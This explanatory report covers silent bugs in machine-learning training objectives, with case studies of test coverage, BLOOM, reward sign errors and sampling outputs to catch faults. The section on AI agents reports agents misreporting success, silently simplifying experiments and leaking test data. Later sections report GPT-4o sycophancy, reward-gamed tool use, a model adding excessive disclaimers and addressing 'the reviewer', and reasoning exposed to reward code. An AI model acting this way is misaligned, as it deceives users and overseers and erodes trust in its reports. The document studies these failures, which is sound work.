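Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no single test was in place at more than 80% of them, though at least half the teams earned some credit for most of the tests. Tests of the whole process were much rarer than most other tests. They often covered serving but not training, partly because training tended to be a collection of improvised scripts and manual steps. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file that prepared its model's inputs had no tests.

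Few teams compared training inputs with serving inputs, even though mismatches between them had caused problems for many teams. The wrong chat format in Tran and Dang's program was such a mismatch.

None of the 28 tests directly checks whether the code computes the loss that the developers intended. The closest one requires unit tests of the model code, for which Breck and colleagues suggest training for one step on random data, checking that the loss falls over a few steps, and checking that the model can memorize its training data. A program with a wrong loss mask passes all three, just as it passes the single-batch checks. Another test checks whether the development metric tracks what users want. It can reveal a badly chosen objective, but it requires an experiment with real users.

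### Counts of tests in open-source projects

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for tests in 9,129 public TensorFlow projects listed on Papers With Code, a site that links research papers to their code. They counted a project as tested if any Python file had "test" in its name or path, and 68% had no such file. The share without real tests may be higher, because researchers often use the name "test.py" for a script that scores a finished model on test data. Of the 2,878 projects counted as tested, only 440 used Python's standard testing library and 284 used pytest, a popular alternative. Others were counted as using TensorFlow's own testing tools, but some of these may merely import TensorFlow.

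The researchers then examined 363 of the tested projects more closely. In 56% of them, the tests were associated with fewer than 30% of the project's files. A program sorted the test files by component, using names in the code, and was right about 89% of the time. More than 70% of the tests covered layers or utilities. Loss functions, optimizers and activation functions were the least tested. The study doesn't show how often projects test data loading, the training loop or the loss mask, because it groups data loading with other utilities and has no category for the other two.

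Wang and colleagues suggest that developers test a loss function only if they wrote it themselves, since most projects call one from an established library. But in the typical mistakes from the PyTorch forum posts, a correct library function receives the wrong input. With the double softmax, for example, a test of the loss function alone passes. A test that includes the end of the network would catch the mistake if it set the final scores to strongly favor the right class and required a loss near zero.

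Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly different conclusion in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*. They sampled 1,588 test cases from 11 popular projects, including a self-driving system and a speech recognizer, and found that a significant share of testing takes place in model training and feature engineering (preparing a model's inputs). But they sorted tests by stage of work instead of by component, and a test in the training stage may check only that the settings are valid or that the program doesn't leak memory. They also excluded projects with fewer than five test files, so their sample can't show how common testing is.

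### Inserted bugs that library tests miss

A project can have many tests that catch few bugs. In *The Unit Test Quality of Deep Learning Libraries* (2021), Jia, Zhong and Huang measured how well the tests for TensorFlow, Keras and Theano catch bugs. They inserted bugs one small change at a time, as in the movie-review classifier experiment, but ran the libraries' own tests instead of training a model. They first ran the tests 20 times on the unmodified code to learn which ones normally pass. A bug counted as caught if it made one of these tests fail, crash or hang.

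In files that have their own tests, the tests caught 1,040 of 1,616 bugs (64%), according to the paper's detailed results. Its summaries give slightly smaller totals. The rate was similar for all three libraries. In files that the tests reach only through other code, the rate was 41%.

Of the 1,040 bugs caught in the first group, 702 crashed a test, 27 made it hang, and only 311 made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line of code that compares a result with the expected one. In the whole group, 887 bugs let the tests run to the end, and assertions caught 35% of these. That is the best available estimate of how well the tests catch silent bugs, though it is probably too low because some of the changes had no effect on the program's results.

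The share that survived depended strongly on the kind of change. The figures below combine the three libraries and cover files with their own tests:

| Change | Bugs inserted | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a decorator (a line that wraps a function in extra behavior) | 106 | 94% |
| Swap True and False | 98 | 66% |
| Alter a piece of text | 181 | 54% |
| Add 1 to a number | 199 | 46% |
| Alter a comparison, such as "equal" to "not equal" | 243 | 26% |
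| Replace an assigned value with nothing | 393 | 22% |
| Swap "and" and "or", or alter a "not" | 256 | 19% |
| Change an arithmetic operation, such as plus to minus | 67 | 18% |

Many decorators only give a function a second name, so removing them may do little harm. Changes to True, False and numbers matter more for the objective, because these values often control settings, such as the label smoothing in the movie-review experiment. Jia and colleagues describe a test that missed a changed default because it always set the value explicitly. In files that the tests reached only indirectly, they missed 87% of the altered numbers.

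One surviving bug changed the objective itself. Keras computes the mean squared error from the difference between each prediction ŷ and its label y, and the altered code used their sum:

correct: (ŷ − y)²  altered: (ŷ + y)²

The altered loss is zero when ŷ = −y, so a network trained on it learns the negative of every label. The loss never goes below zero, and a network whose outputs can be negative learns −y as easily as y, so the curve looks normal. According to Jia and colleagues, the tests missed the bug because they checked the type and shape of the result but not its value.

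Keras also has a direct test of this loss, which checks that the result for six predictions and six labels is 49.5. The altered formula gives about 100.2, so this test should fail. The altered formula probably survived only tests that use the loss as part of a larger program. A test with an answer worked out by hand catches a bug that a test of training can miss.

TensorFlow's 689 assertions for data preparation code caught only five inserted bugs, and Theano's 188 caught three. Jia and colleagues don't report how many bugs they inserted in that code, so these figures don't give detection rates.

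The study covers only the Python code of library versions from around 2020, and it leaves out PyTorch. But the libraries it covers have thousands of assertions each, so the tests in an ordinary research project, if it has any, probably catch fewer silent bugs.

### Stored reference runs

Because nobody knows the correct loss curve in advance, developers sometimes test a program by training a model for a few steps and comparing the result with one from an earlier version. This can show that a code change has altered training, but it can't show that the earlier version was right.

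Suppose the correct loss on a 200-token reply is 1.035, and a mask that drops the end token lowers it to 1.00, as in the earlier example. The test allows a difference of 1%:

| Program that made the stored run | Program under test | Difference in loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faulty | −3.4% | Fails |
| Faulty | Faulty | 0% | Passes |
| Faulty | Repaired | +3.5% | Fails |

A golden test compares a new training run with a stored one. If the stored run contained the bug, the test passes while the bug remains and fails when someone fixes it. The developer who fixed it then has to work out why the test failed and replace the stored result. Breck and colleagues advise against golden tests. Random variation makes them fail, a failure gives little hint of its cause, and teams tend to update the stored result without investigating.

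Comparing a resumed run with an uninterrupted one has a similar limit. NVIDIA's 1% rule for resumed runs in Megatron-Bridge can expose a lost optimizer state, but both runs use the same loss code, so they would share any mistake in it.

Wen and colleagues note that frameworks test their own implementation of each new model, while users train it with their own settings, data and checkpoints. Different teams also maintain the underlying libraries. In a study they cite of bugs in such dependencies, half surfaced in a different library from the one that caused them. A run can therefore be wrong even when every part passes its own tests. Their system records how a run compares with an accepted earlier one, but doesn't yet use the comparison to pass or fail the run. When they find a bug, they add the least resource-intensive check that would catch it again.

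### Why tests are scarce

A unit test should finish quickly and need no outside data, but Breck and colleagues note that training is slow and often draws on many data sources. This explains why few teams test whole training runs, but not why they leave the loss mask untested, since they can check it without training.

Randomness makes tests harder to write, because developers have to choose how much variation to allow. Jia and colleagues cite a finding that between 5% and 24% of test cases in deep learning libraries check that a result falls within a range, and that developers often adjust these ranges later. But many of the checks that matter most for the objective involve no randomness. For example, the same tokens count toward the loss every time, unless the program deliberately cuts texts at random.

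Much training code also starts as a single experiment. *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding mistakes in scientific programs, argues that most scientists write software as a means to an end and rarely have an expert to review it. Wang and colleagues mention projects that consist of notebooks, which mix code with its output and are awkward to test. A team that expects to discard its code next month has little reason to write tests, although others may copy the code after the team's paper appears.

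Finally, teams rely on one another to catch errors. Several teams told Breck and colleagues that a larger team upstream would notice any problem in the data, or that the engineers of a larger system would notice bad predictions. But the larger team may not check what the smaller one needs, and ordinary variation in the larger system can hide a small system's errors.

### AI agents as programmers and reviewers

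AI agents now write and run many experiments, and several studies have measured how often their work is wrong without producing an error message. None measures how often an agent writes a training loop with the wrong objective. The closest figure comes from *Beyond the Text* (2026), which compared 96 agent-written research projects with the papers the agents wrote about them. In 28 projects (29%), the code didn't match the paper's claims. Ten had a substantial difference in the implementation, and seven let test data or labels leak into training. Some projects had more than one problem.

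In eight projects where the code didn't match the reported method, rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers. Like comparison with a stored reference run, this check can miss a bug because the same faulty program produces the same result again. Not all of the mismatches count as bugs in the training objective, since an agent may have deliberately changed the method without reporting it.

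Agents can also simplify a difficult experiment without saying so. According to *Beyond Execution* (2026), they may use less data, fewer training steps or random weights, and the program can still finish normally with plausible metrics. Some of these substitutions are easy to detect. For example, the starting loss shows whether the model has random weights instead of the released ones.

Leaks of test data into training are hard to see because they improve the score. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a system of agents that builds machine learning programs. The generated scripts sometimes used test data while preparing the training data, so the paper adds a step in which a language model reads only the data preparation code and rewrites it if it finds a leak. The paper doesn't report how often leaks occurred.

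Studies of other kinds of software give some idea of how often agents fail silently. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 attempts by agents to repair security flaws and confirms 170 silent failures, or 17%. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run on 19 of 50 repair tasks, and all of those patches failed the project's tests. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and security repairs differ from training code, so neither figure predicts how often agents fail silently on bugs in training objectives.

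An agent's own report is weak evidence that its code works. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the results passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results once the system required proof before accepting a claim. If an agent writes both the loss mask and its test, the test can contain the same misunderstanding. The agent may also run the faulty code and copy the output into the test as the expected value, which creates another stored reference that contains the bug. A person can avoid this by writing down, before the agent starts, which tokens in one example should count toward the loss.

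Agents may be more useful as reviewers. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search public projects for bugs and judged 85% of the findings valid. The agents' findings more often involved faulty logic that made a program's behavior subtly wrong, while the bugs that maintainers fixed more often involved visible failures or differences between documented and actual behavior. A bug in the training objective can fit either description, and finding one still depends on whether anyone has documented the intended objective. Maintainers would also have to act on the reports, and *PROBE* estimates that at their current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

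## Bugs found in the middle of large training runs

A bug that passes a team's tests may go unnoticed through weeks of training. Companies rarely publish what went wrong during their runs, but a few open projects have released logs, code changes and retrospectives, which often record how a bug was found and what the team did about it.

### BLOOM-176B

BLOOM-176B is a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an open research project, began training it on March 11, 2022, on a public supercomputer in France. The run used 384 GPUs, with 48 for each copy of the model, so eight copies trained side by side (BigScience, 2022). Within each copy, the program split most layers among four GPUs. The optimizer came from an unmerged development branch of DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs (BigScience, *tr11 176B ML*, 2022).

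The program did not split the LayerNorm layers. These are the small normalization layers from the earlier TrainCheck example, and their copies on the four GPUs had to match. Before each update, the optimizer was supposed to clip the gradient, which means shortening it to length 1 whenever it is longer:

g′ = g · min(1, 1/|g|)

Jiang and colleagues, who developed TrainCheck, explain that a bug clipped the gradients of the LayerNorm layers on only the first GPU. The other GPUs updated their copies of these layers with unclipped gradients.

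When the gradient's norm is below 1, g and g′ are the same and the bug has no effect. Two log lines that BigScience quotes, from an early trial and from the end of the first pass through the data, have gradient norms of 0.765 and 0.132. The bug may therefore have mattered on only some steps, but each of those steps made the copies' weights differ. Suppose the gradient has norm 1 at every step until one bad batch quadruples it. The first GPU clips it back to 1 and the others don't. Ten steps later, with the run's Adam settings (averaging factors of 0.9 and 0.95), the unclipped copies take updates about 8% smaller than the clipped copy's, because the spike lasts longer in the average of squared gradients than in the average of gradients. The updates eventually become equal again, but the weights stay different.

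The loss and accuracy looked normal throughout, because the program computed the loss with the four differing copies in use and the rest of the network could adapt to them. Trouble arises when a team merges the four parts into one file, which has room for only one copy of each LayerNorm layer. Teams do this when training ends or when they move the run to a different arrangement of GPUs. BigScience moved to half as many machines on July 4, day 115 of the run, so the merge would have exposed the fault by then. The developers found it much earlier, while investigating another error.

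Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model to see what merging does to the loss:

| Training steps | Increase in validation loss after merging | Increase in test loss after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.14% | 2.74% |
| 4,000 | 3.05% | 4.67% |

The damage grew with the length of training, but these runs were short and used a model far smaller than BLOOM, so they don't show how much damage BLOOM would have suffered.

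According to the same paper, the BLOOM fault went undetected for 10 days, the developers took 12 days to diagnose and resolve it, and merging the weights and limiting the damage took 9 days beyond the first 10. BigScience's records show that a developer, thomasw21 (2022), had a repair under review in *Sync layer norm* on March 24, 13 days after training began, which fits detection at around day 10. A colleague described the repair as a workaround until the team could fix the 32-bit weights that the optimizer stores, and this remaining work fits the 9 further days. The 12 days may run from the start of training to the workaround.

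The workaround averaged the four copies each time the network used them. Its first version also had a bug: the function that added up the copies overwrote the stored weights with the total. With four equal copies of a weight w, the first pass would use the correct value, the second would use 4w and the third 16w. The developers noticed when a test that saved and resumed a short run crashed. thomasw21 changed the function to work on a temporary copy, and the team restarted the training job with the patch.

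DeepSpeed's developers also corrected the optimizer. The change log of DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism* lists clipping the parameters on all GPUs that share a layer, along with several other corrections to clipping and the gradient norm. In notes from the end of the run, BigScience still warned that converting a checkpoint changes the loss by a tiny amount, because the conversion averages the copies. Averaging identical copies would change nothing, so the copies seem to have still differed at least slightly.

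This bug was in how the optimizer lowered the loss, so it was not strictly an objective bug. The code computed the intended loss from the intended tokens. But the loss curve came from a network with four versions of its LayerNorm weights, while the model BigScience meant to release had one.

Similar bugs have since turned up in the same library. DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* repairs a calculation that counted only the first GPU's share of a split model, which made the gradient norm wrong by about a factor of two. If the calculated norm is half the true value, clipping doesn't start until the true norm reaches twice the intended cap. Another DeepSpeed fix applies to runs that add up gradients over several small batches before each update. The optimizer left the last small batch out of the average across GPUs, so each GPU entered the update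 with a different gradient. In the developers' test, which uses four small batches per update, the GPUs would fail to average a quarter of the gradient.

### Other recorded cases

BigScience also had obvious failures. A prototype with 104 billion parameters would not train past the first few thousand steps. The cause was a default setting that drew the random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. For BLOOM-176B the team used √(1/(3 × 14,336)), or about 0.0048, where 14,336 is the width of the network. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a guide that draws on this work, gives the smaller value as one reason the larger model trained stably.

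In May 2022, the BLOOM run froze while computing the validation loss. stas00 (2022) reports that a tool for inspecting the stuck processes pointed to a known flaw in PyTorch's data loader that an earlier fix had supposedly removed. The team stopped using parallel processes to load the validation data. This slowed training by about 3%, or 5 of roughly 150 TFLOPs (trillion operations per second).

The same guide describes dozens of loss spikes in the training of Google's PaLM that the developers never explained. They restarted from a checkpoint before each spike and skipped the batches of data around it. This got training past the spikes, but it would also hide a bug that only certain data trigger.

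Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, saw loss spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model. The model lacked QK Norm, which rescales queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly each token attends to the others. The team had considered it optional because earlier trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly without it. The developers added it mid-run, kept the optimizer's state, and gradually raised the learning rate again. The loss jumped at first, returned to its earlier trend within about 6.5 billion tokens, and then settled slightly below it.

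Meta published a 114-page logbook of the training of OPT-175B, which ran from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. sam.onl (2026), a talk on large-scale training, counts 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines. The web page *opt 175b* estimates that the run was computing only 52% to 59% of the time, or about 33 days over two months. These figures reflect the interruptions and do not show whether the training objective was wrong. But every restart relies on the code that restores a checkpoint, and a bug in that code can go unnoticed, as the lost step count in GLM-5.3-Flash did.

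The cases with a known symptom and response compare as follows:

| Case | What the loss showed | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B, drifting LayerNorm copies | Nothing unusual | Chance discovery during another investigation | Patched the code and continued |
| BLOOM-176B, frozen validation | Not recorded | The run stopped | Patched the code and continued |
| 104-billion-parameter prototype | Failure within a few thousand steps | The loss itself | Started again with smaller weights |
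| PaLM, loss spikes | Sudden jumps | The loss itself | Rolled back and skipped data |
| Marin 32B, loss spikes | Sudden jumps | The loss itself | Changed the model and continued |

None of the five bugs changed the objective, partly because these were all pretraining runs, in which the model learns to predict nearly every token of ordinary text. Such runs have no reward or chat template and usually need no loss mask, so there are fewer places for an objective bug. Four of the bugs damaged only the optimization, and the frozen validation affected neither the objective nor its optimization. Fine-tuning and reward-based training have rewards, chat templates and loss masks, but public logs of them are scarcer, although Anthropic is known to have rolled back reward-based training in 2026.

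The logs also come from a few projects that chose to publish them and, like the bug reports counted earlier, include only the problems somebody noticed. Only one fault in the table left the loss looking normal, and the BLOOM developers found it by luck. The absence of objective bugs from these records is therefore weak evidence that such bugs are rare.

### Hardware that corrupts numbers

Sometimes the code is correct but a chip computes the wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Memory chips can correct some flipped bits, but this doesn't protect against mistakes made during a calculation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites published reports that such corruption occurred roughly every one to two weeks while Google trained its Gemini models, and six times during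 a 54-day run at Meta.

To simulate the problem, the researchers trained small language models on one GPU with a fixed seed, flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to matrix multiplications and restored it afterwards. In their first experiment, they did this to one in five multiplication instructions of each kind, on one in ten training steps.

The result depended almost entirely on which bit they flipped. A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven bits for its digits. Flipping a digit bit changes the number by at most half its size. Flipping exponent bit j, counted from 0, multiplies or divides it by 2 to the power 2ʲ:

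| Exponent bit | Factor | Effect on the 60-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2, 4 or 16 | No measurable change |
| 3 and 4 | 256 or 65,536 | Higher evaluation loss |
| 5 to 7 | More than 4 billion | Invalid numbers |

Flipping the sign bit had no noticeable effect. Unlike an inverted sign in the loss, it changes the sign of only a few numbers among millions, and only on some steps.

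Further tests compared faults in different parts of a training step. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused jumps in the loss that vanished at once, which can look like ordinary instability. Faults in the backward pass sometimes raised the gradient norm from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁹. Clipping brings the norm back down, but it shrinks the correct entries along with the corrupted one, so the update contains almost none of the true gradient. In most tests, the evaluation loss stayed near normal even though the final parameters differed from those of the clean run. The difference in parameters alone doesn't prove harm, since a harmless one-bit change at the start also causes one.

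*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a fault's effect remains at the end of training. In two models with fewer than 140 million parameters, the researchers flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers on 1% of the training steps. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss when they occurred but left the largest difference at the end. Faults elsewhere in the forward pass made the loss jump, but their effects mostly faded. According to the paper, a corrupted query or key changes which tokens the model attends to without producing unusually large values, so neither the loss nor a monitor of value sizes reveals it, but the altered attention still affects later updates.

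This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that the forward pass is fairly robust. But they judged the damage against a spread of 0.006 in evaluation loss across ten seeds, while repeated clean runs in the newer study ended within 0.0005 of one another. A lasting difference of 0.002 would therefore be obvious in the newer study but hidden by the variation between seeds in the earlier one. Neither study shows whether a difference of that size would matter for a finished model.

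Both studies used fault rates chosen for experiments on small models, and Altenbernd and colleagues describe theirs as stress tests. The faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected affected only matrix multiplication, but real faults may also occur elsewhere. They cite work on faulty machines from a production cluster in which checksums on matrix multiplication found few of the errors, which suggests that the errors arose in other parts of the chips.

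Silent hardware corruption damages the optimization without changing the intended objective, but it can look just like a coding mistake. Replaying the suspect step from a checkpoint on a different machine helps to tell them apart, because a coding error gives the same wrong result again and a hardware fault usually doesn't. Training has to be deterministic for this test, or ordinary variation between machines will make the results hard to compare.

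Because many faults come and go, the simplest remedy is to repeat the step. Altenbernd and colleagues flag suspicious updates and recompute only the most recent step, which largely removed the damage in their tests. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. This comparison would miss a chip that makes the same error both times. Their full set of protections slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Earlier researchers suggested regularly comparing checksums of the parameters across copies of the model. Comparing checksums across the four GPUs that share a layer would have exposed BLOOM's drifting LayerNorm weights soon after the first clipped step.

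### Continue, patch, roll back or restart

Once a team finds a fault, it can leave the fault in place, patch the code and continue from the current weights, go back to a checkpoint from before the fault, or start over. Starting BLOOM over on day 13 would have discarded

13 × 24 × 384 ≈ 120,000 GPU-hours

or about 12% of the roughly one million hours that Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports for the whole run. Rolling back would have cost nearly as much, because the fault was present from the beginning. Patching cost an extra sum across GPUs whenever the network used a LayerNorm layer, along with the engineers' time. Nobody trained a second BLOOM without the fault, so any lasting loss of quality is unknown.

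A team can roll back only as far as its saved checkpoints allow. BigScience initially saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. At about two minutes per step, a crash just before the next save would lose more than eight hours of work, and after losing a few hours to a crash, the developers considered saving every four hours. Each full checkpoint takes up 2.3 terabytes, so they could not keep them all, and their stated minimum was one for every 10% of the run. On that schedule, if a bug was discovered late, the last clean checkpoint could be about ten days older than the bug.

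After an objective bug, the current weights may be less useful than they seem. In the earlier two-parameter example, the faulty code pulled the model toward (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). If the team corrects the target and keeps the learning rate at 0.1, getting within 0.1 of the right point takes 22 steps from the untrained model, 19 from the weights at step 7, and 22 from the weights at step 50, so the 50 faulty steps saved no training time. A missing end token is a much milder case, since the model then only has to learn to stop. Whether to patch or restart therefore depends on how much of the training served the intended objective.

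Marin's developers treated their patch as an experiment they could discard if the loss blew up. This approach suits optimization bugs, where a falling loss means progress both before and after the patch. Fixing an objective bug changes what the loss measures. Restoring a missing end token to the loss mask, for example, can raise the reported loss without any change to the model, so a team that watches only the loss curve could conclude that the fix made things worse. The team needs a measure that the fix doesn't redefine, such as the share of replies that end properly.

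A patch can also introduce a new bug, as BigScience's first workaround did, and so can an ordinary software update during a run. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) describes a safeguard for a modified version of torchtitan, a PyTorch training program. The laboratory merged updates from the original program 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, a short deterministic run had to reproduce the baseline's loss, gradient norm and peak memory use exactly. The laboratory also fixes the data, because re-downloaded data can break the comparison. An exact match shows that the update did not change the tested calculation but, as with any golden test, it does not show that the baseline was correct.

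## Reading model outputs to find objective bugs

One of the earliest public records of reward-based training describes an inverted reward sign. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The training program then tried to maximize

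average r − β · KL(π, ρ)

Here r is the predicted reward, and KL(π, ρ) is the KL divergence between the model in training, π, and the original language model, ρ. The number β sets how strongly the program penalizes π for moving away from ρ.

While reorganizing the code, the developers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, probably because the program combined the reward and a penalty for moving away from natural language into one number, so flipping its sign would also have rewarded the model for moving away. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked as intended. The model therefore learned to write natural text that people would rate as badly as possible. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when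 continuing an innocent passage.

A run with this bug can look normal, as a short calculation shows. With the correct objective, the best possible model gives a continuation y a probability proportional to ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The bug puts a minus sign in the exponent. Suppose ρ gives two continuations equal probability, their rewards are 1 and −1, and β is 0.5. Correct training moves the probabilities to 98% and 2%, and faulty training reverses them. Both models have the same KL divergence from the original, and gibberish stays rare in both because ρ gives it almost no probability. In the paper's main sentiment experiments, the program adjusted β to hold the divergence at a set value, which a faulty run could reach just as well.

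The developers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line. This implies that labelers saw the offensive text during training. But their task was to pick the best of four continuations, so their labels didn't show when all four were terrible.

### What samples reveal that metrics hide

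Sampling a reply uses the trained parameters and the text-generation code, but not the loss mask, the label shift or the reward function. A bug in any of those three can make the reply worse, but it can't hide the damage from a reader who knows roughly what the developers wanted. Anyone who read a few of the GPT-2 model's continuations would have known that something was wrong without seeing the code.

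Sampling shares some code with training, so it can hide some bugs. If a program trains a model on the wrong chat format and then samples from it in the same format, the replies can look normal. The fault appears only when users reach the model through software that applies the official format, so a team should also sample through that software. Many viewers strip special tokens, so the reader can't see whether a reply ended properly or hit the maximum length. Printing the raw text and its length avoids this. Faults that only weaken learning, such as the bf16 rounding that erased most updates, may change the text too little for a reader to notice.

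### How many samples to read

If a fault is visible in a share f of a model's outputs, a random sample of n outputs misses it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1% of outputs, a team that reads 50 random outputs has a 61% chance of missing it, and a team that reads 300 has a 5% chance. In general, a team has to read about 3/f outputs to bring the chance of a miss down to 5%, where f is the fraction of outputs with the fault.

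Real faults can be much rarer than 1%. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes OpenAI's explanation that a bug during training had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often a later model, GPT-5.4, still did this, and found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. The last row of the table uses that rate:

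| Share of outputs with the fault | Missed by 50 samples | Missed by 300 samples | Samples needed for a 5% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.035% | 98% | 90% | about 8,500 |

A missing end token is at the easy end of this scale, since a single reply usually reveals it.

The formula assumes that the reader recognizes the fault on sight. Noticing it only half the time has the same effect as halving its frequency, so a reader would miss a 1% fault in 300 samples 22% of the time. Recognition is hard when the fault is a matter of quality. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often people agreed on the best of four sentiment continuations. An author and a labeler agreed 44% of the time and two authors 62%, compared with 25% for random choices. Readers reliably find obvious faults, but they need a specific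 question to find subtle ones.

### Patterns that no single reply reveals

Some faults are visible only across many outputs. In the same paper, the researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. It learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for posts and 84% for articles. Each summary looked fine on its own, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 article summaries to be accurate. They used a program to compare summaries with their sources and measure the copying. They concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

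In a more recent example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch, which did not seem alarming at the time. One mention in one answer is harmless, so a person reading 300 replies could have seen a few and thought nothing of it.

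The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for where it was concentrated. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared outputs from reward-based training that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with those words. The habit had also spread to replies without that personality, partly because OpenAI had reused model outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees soon noticed goblins in its outputs too.

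Other investigations could follow the same sequence. Readers suspected a problem, a word count confirmed it, a breakdown by type of use showed where it was concentrated, and a comparison of reward scores identified the source. The investigation took several months because the first count covered all of ChatGPT, which made the problem look small. Sampling each personality or task separately would have exposed it sooner.

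### Readers against metrics

The best-documented disagreement between readers and metrics concerns an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version that tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the checks before release had these results:

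| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed datasets, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

The hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, finished the rollout on April 25, and began to reverse it three days later. It now calls the release the wrong decision. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The reward code may well have done what its developers wrote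 it to do, so this could be a poor choice of objective rather than a bug, but testers could notice the change in tone and style in either case.

The case supports relying on people to read model outputs, though less strongly than it first seems. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. If this happens with half of all releases, their unease is weak evidence. An impression that something is off also gives developers little to investigate, whereas a report that the model agreed with nine of ten bad ideas would have been hard to dismiss. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals even when user trials look good, and has added sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

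*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of reward-based training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also started adding excessive disclaimers, which earned it a reward for honesty. Both habits were visible in the text. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned them and changed the training environments, which consist of simulated tasks and the code that scores them.

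By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them, and made every repaired environment pass a new review. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong configurations. That figure doesn't account for flaws that escaped the review, and Anthropic acknowledges in its post that some did.

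Human reviewers were also a weak point in this process. They decided what to do about environments that automated monitors had flagged as suspicious. Sometimes they dismissed a real problem as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in training too long. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happened, but says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert.

None of these accounts is evidence that human reading is the main defense against objective bugs. In Wen and colleagues' tests, comparisons with a reference were the first to detect nearly all the silent problems, often before there was a trained model whose outputs someone could read. Reading matters most where no reference exists, as with a reward that a team designed itself, and for faults that nobody thought to test for. The published cases are also a biased sample, because they would not include a fault that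 every reader missed.

### Reading what the reward code receives

A model's replies can look normal while the reward code receives the wrong input. Claude models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text away from the reward code, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's disclosures of cases where this failed. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 had exposed less than 0.01% of episodes. Anthropic traced leaks of this kind to several misconfigurations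 in its software for training environments.

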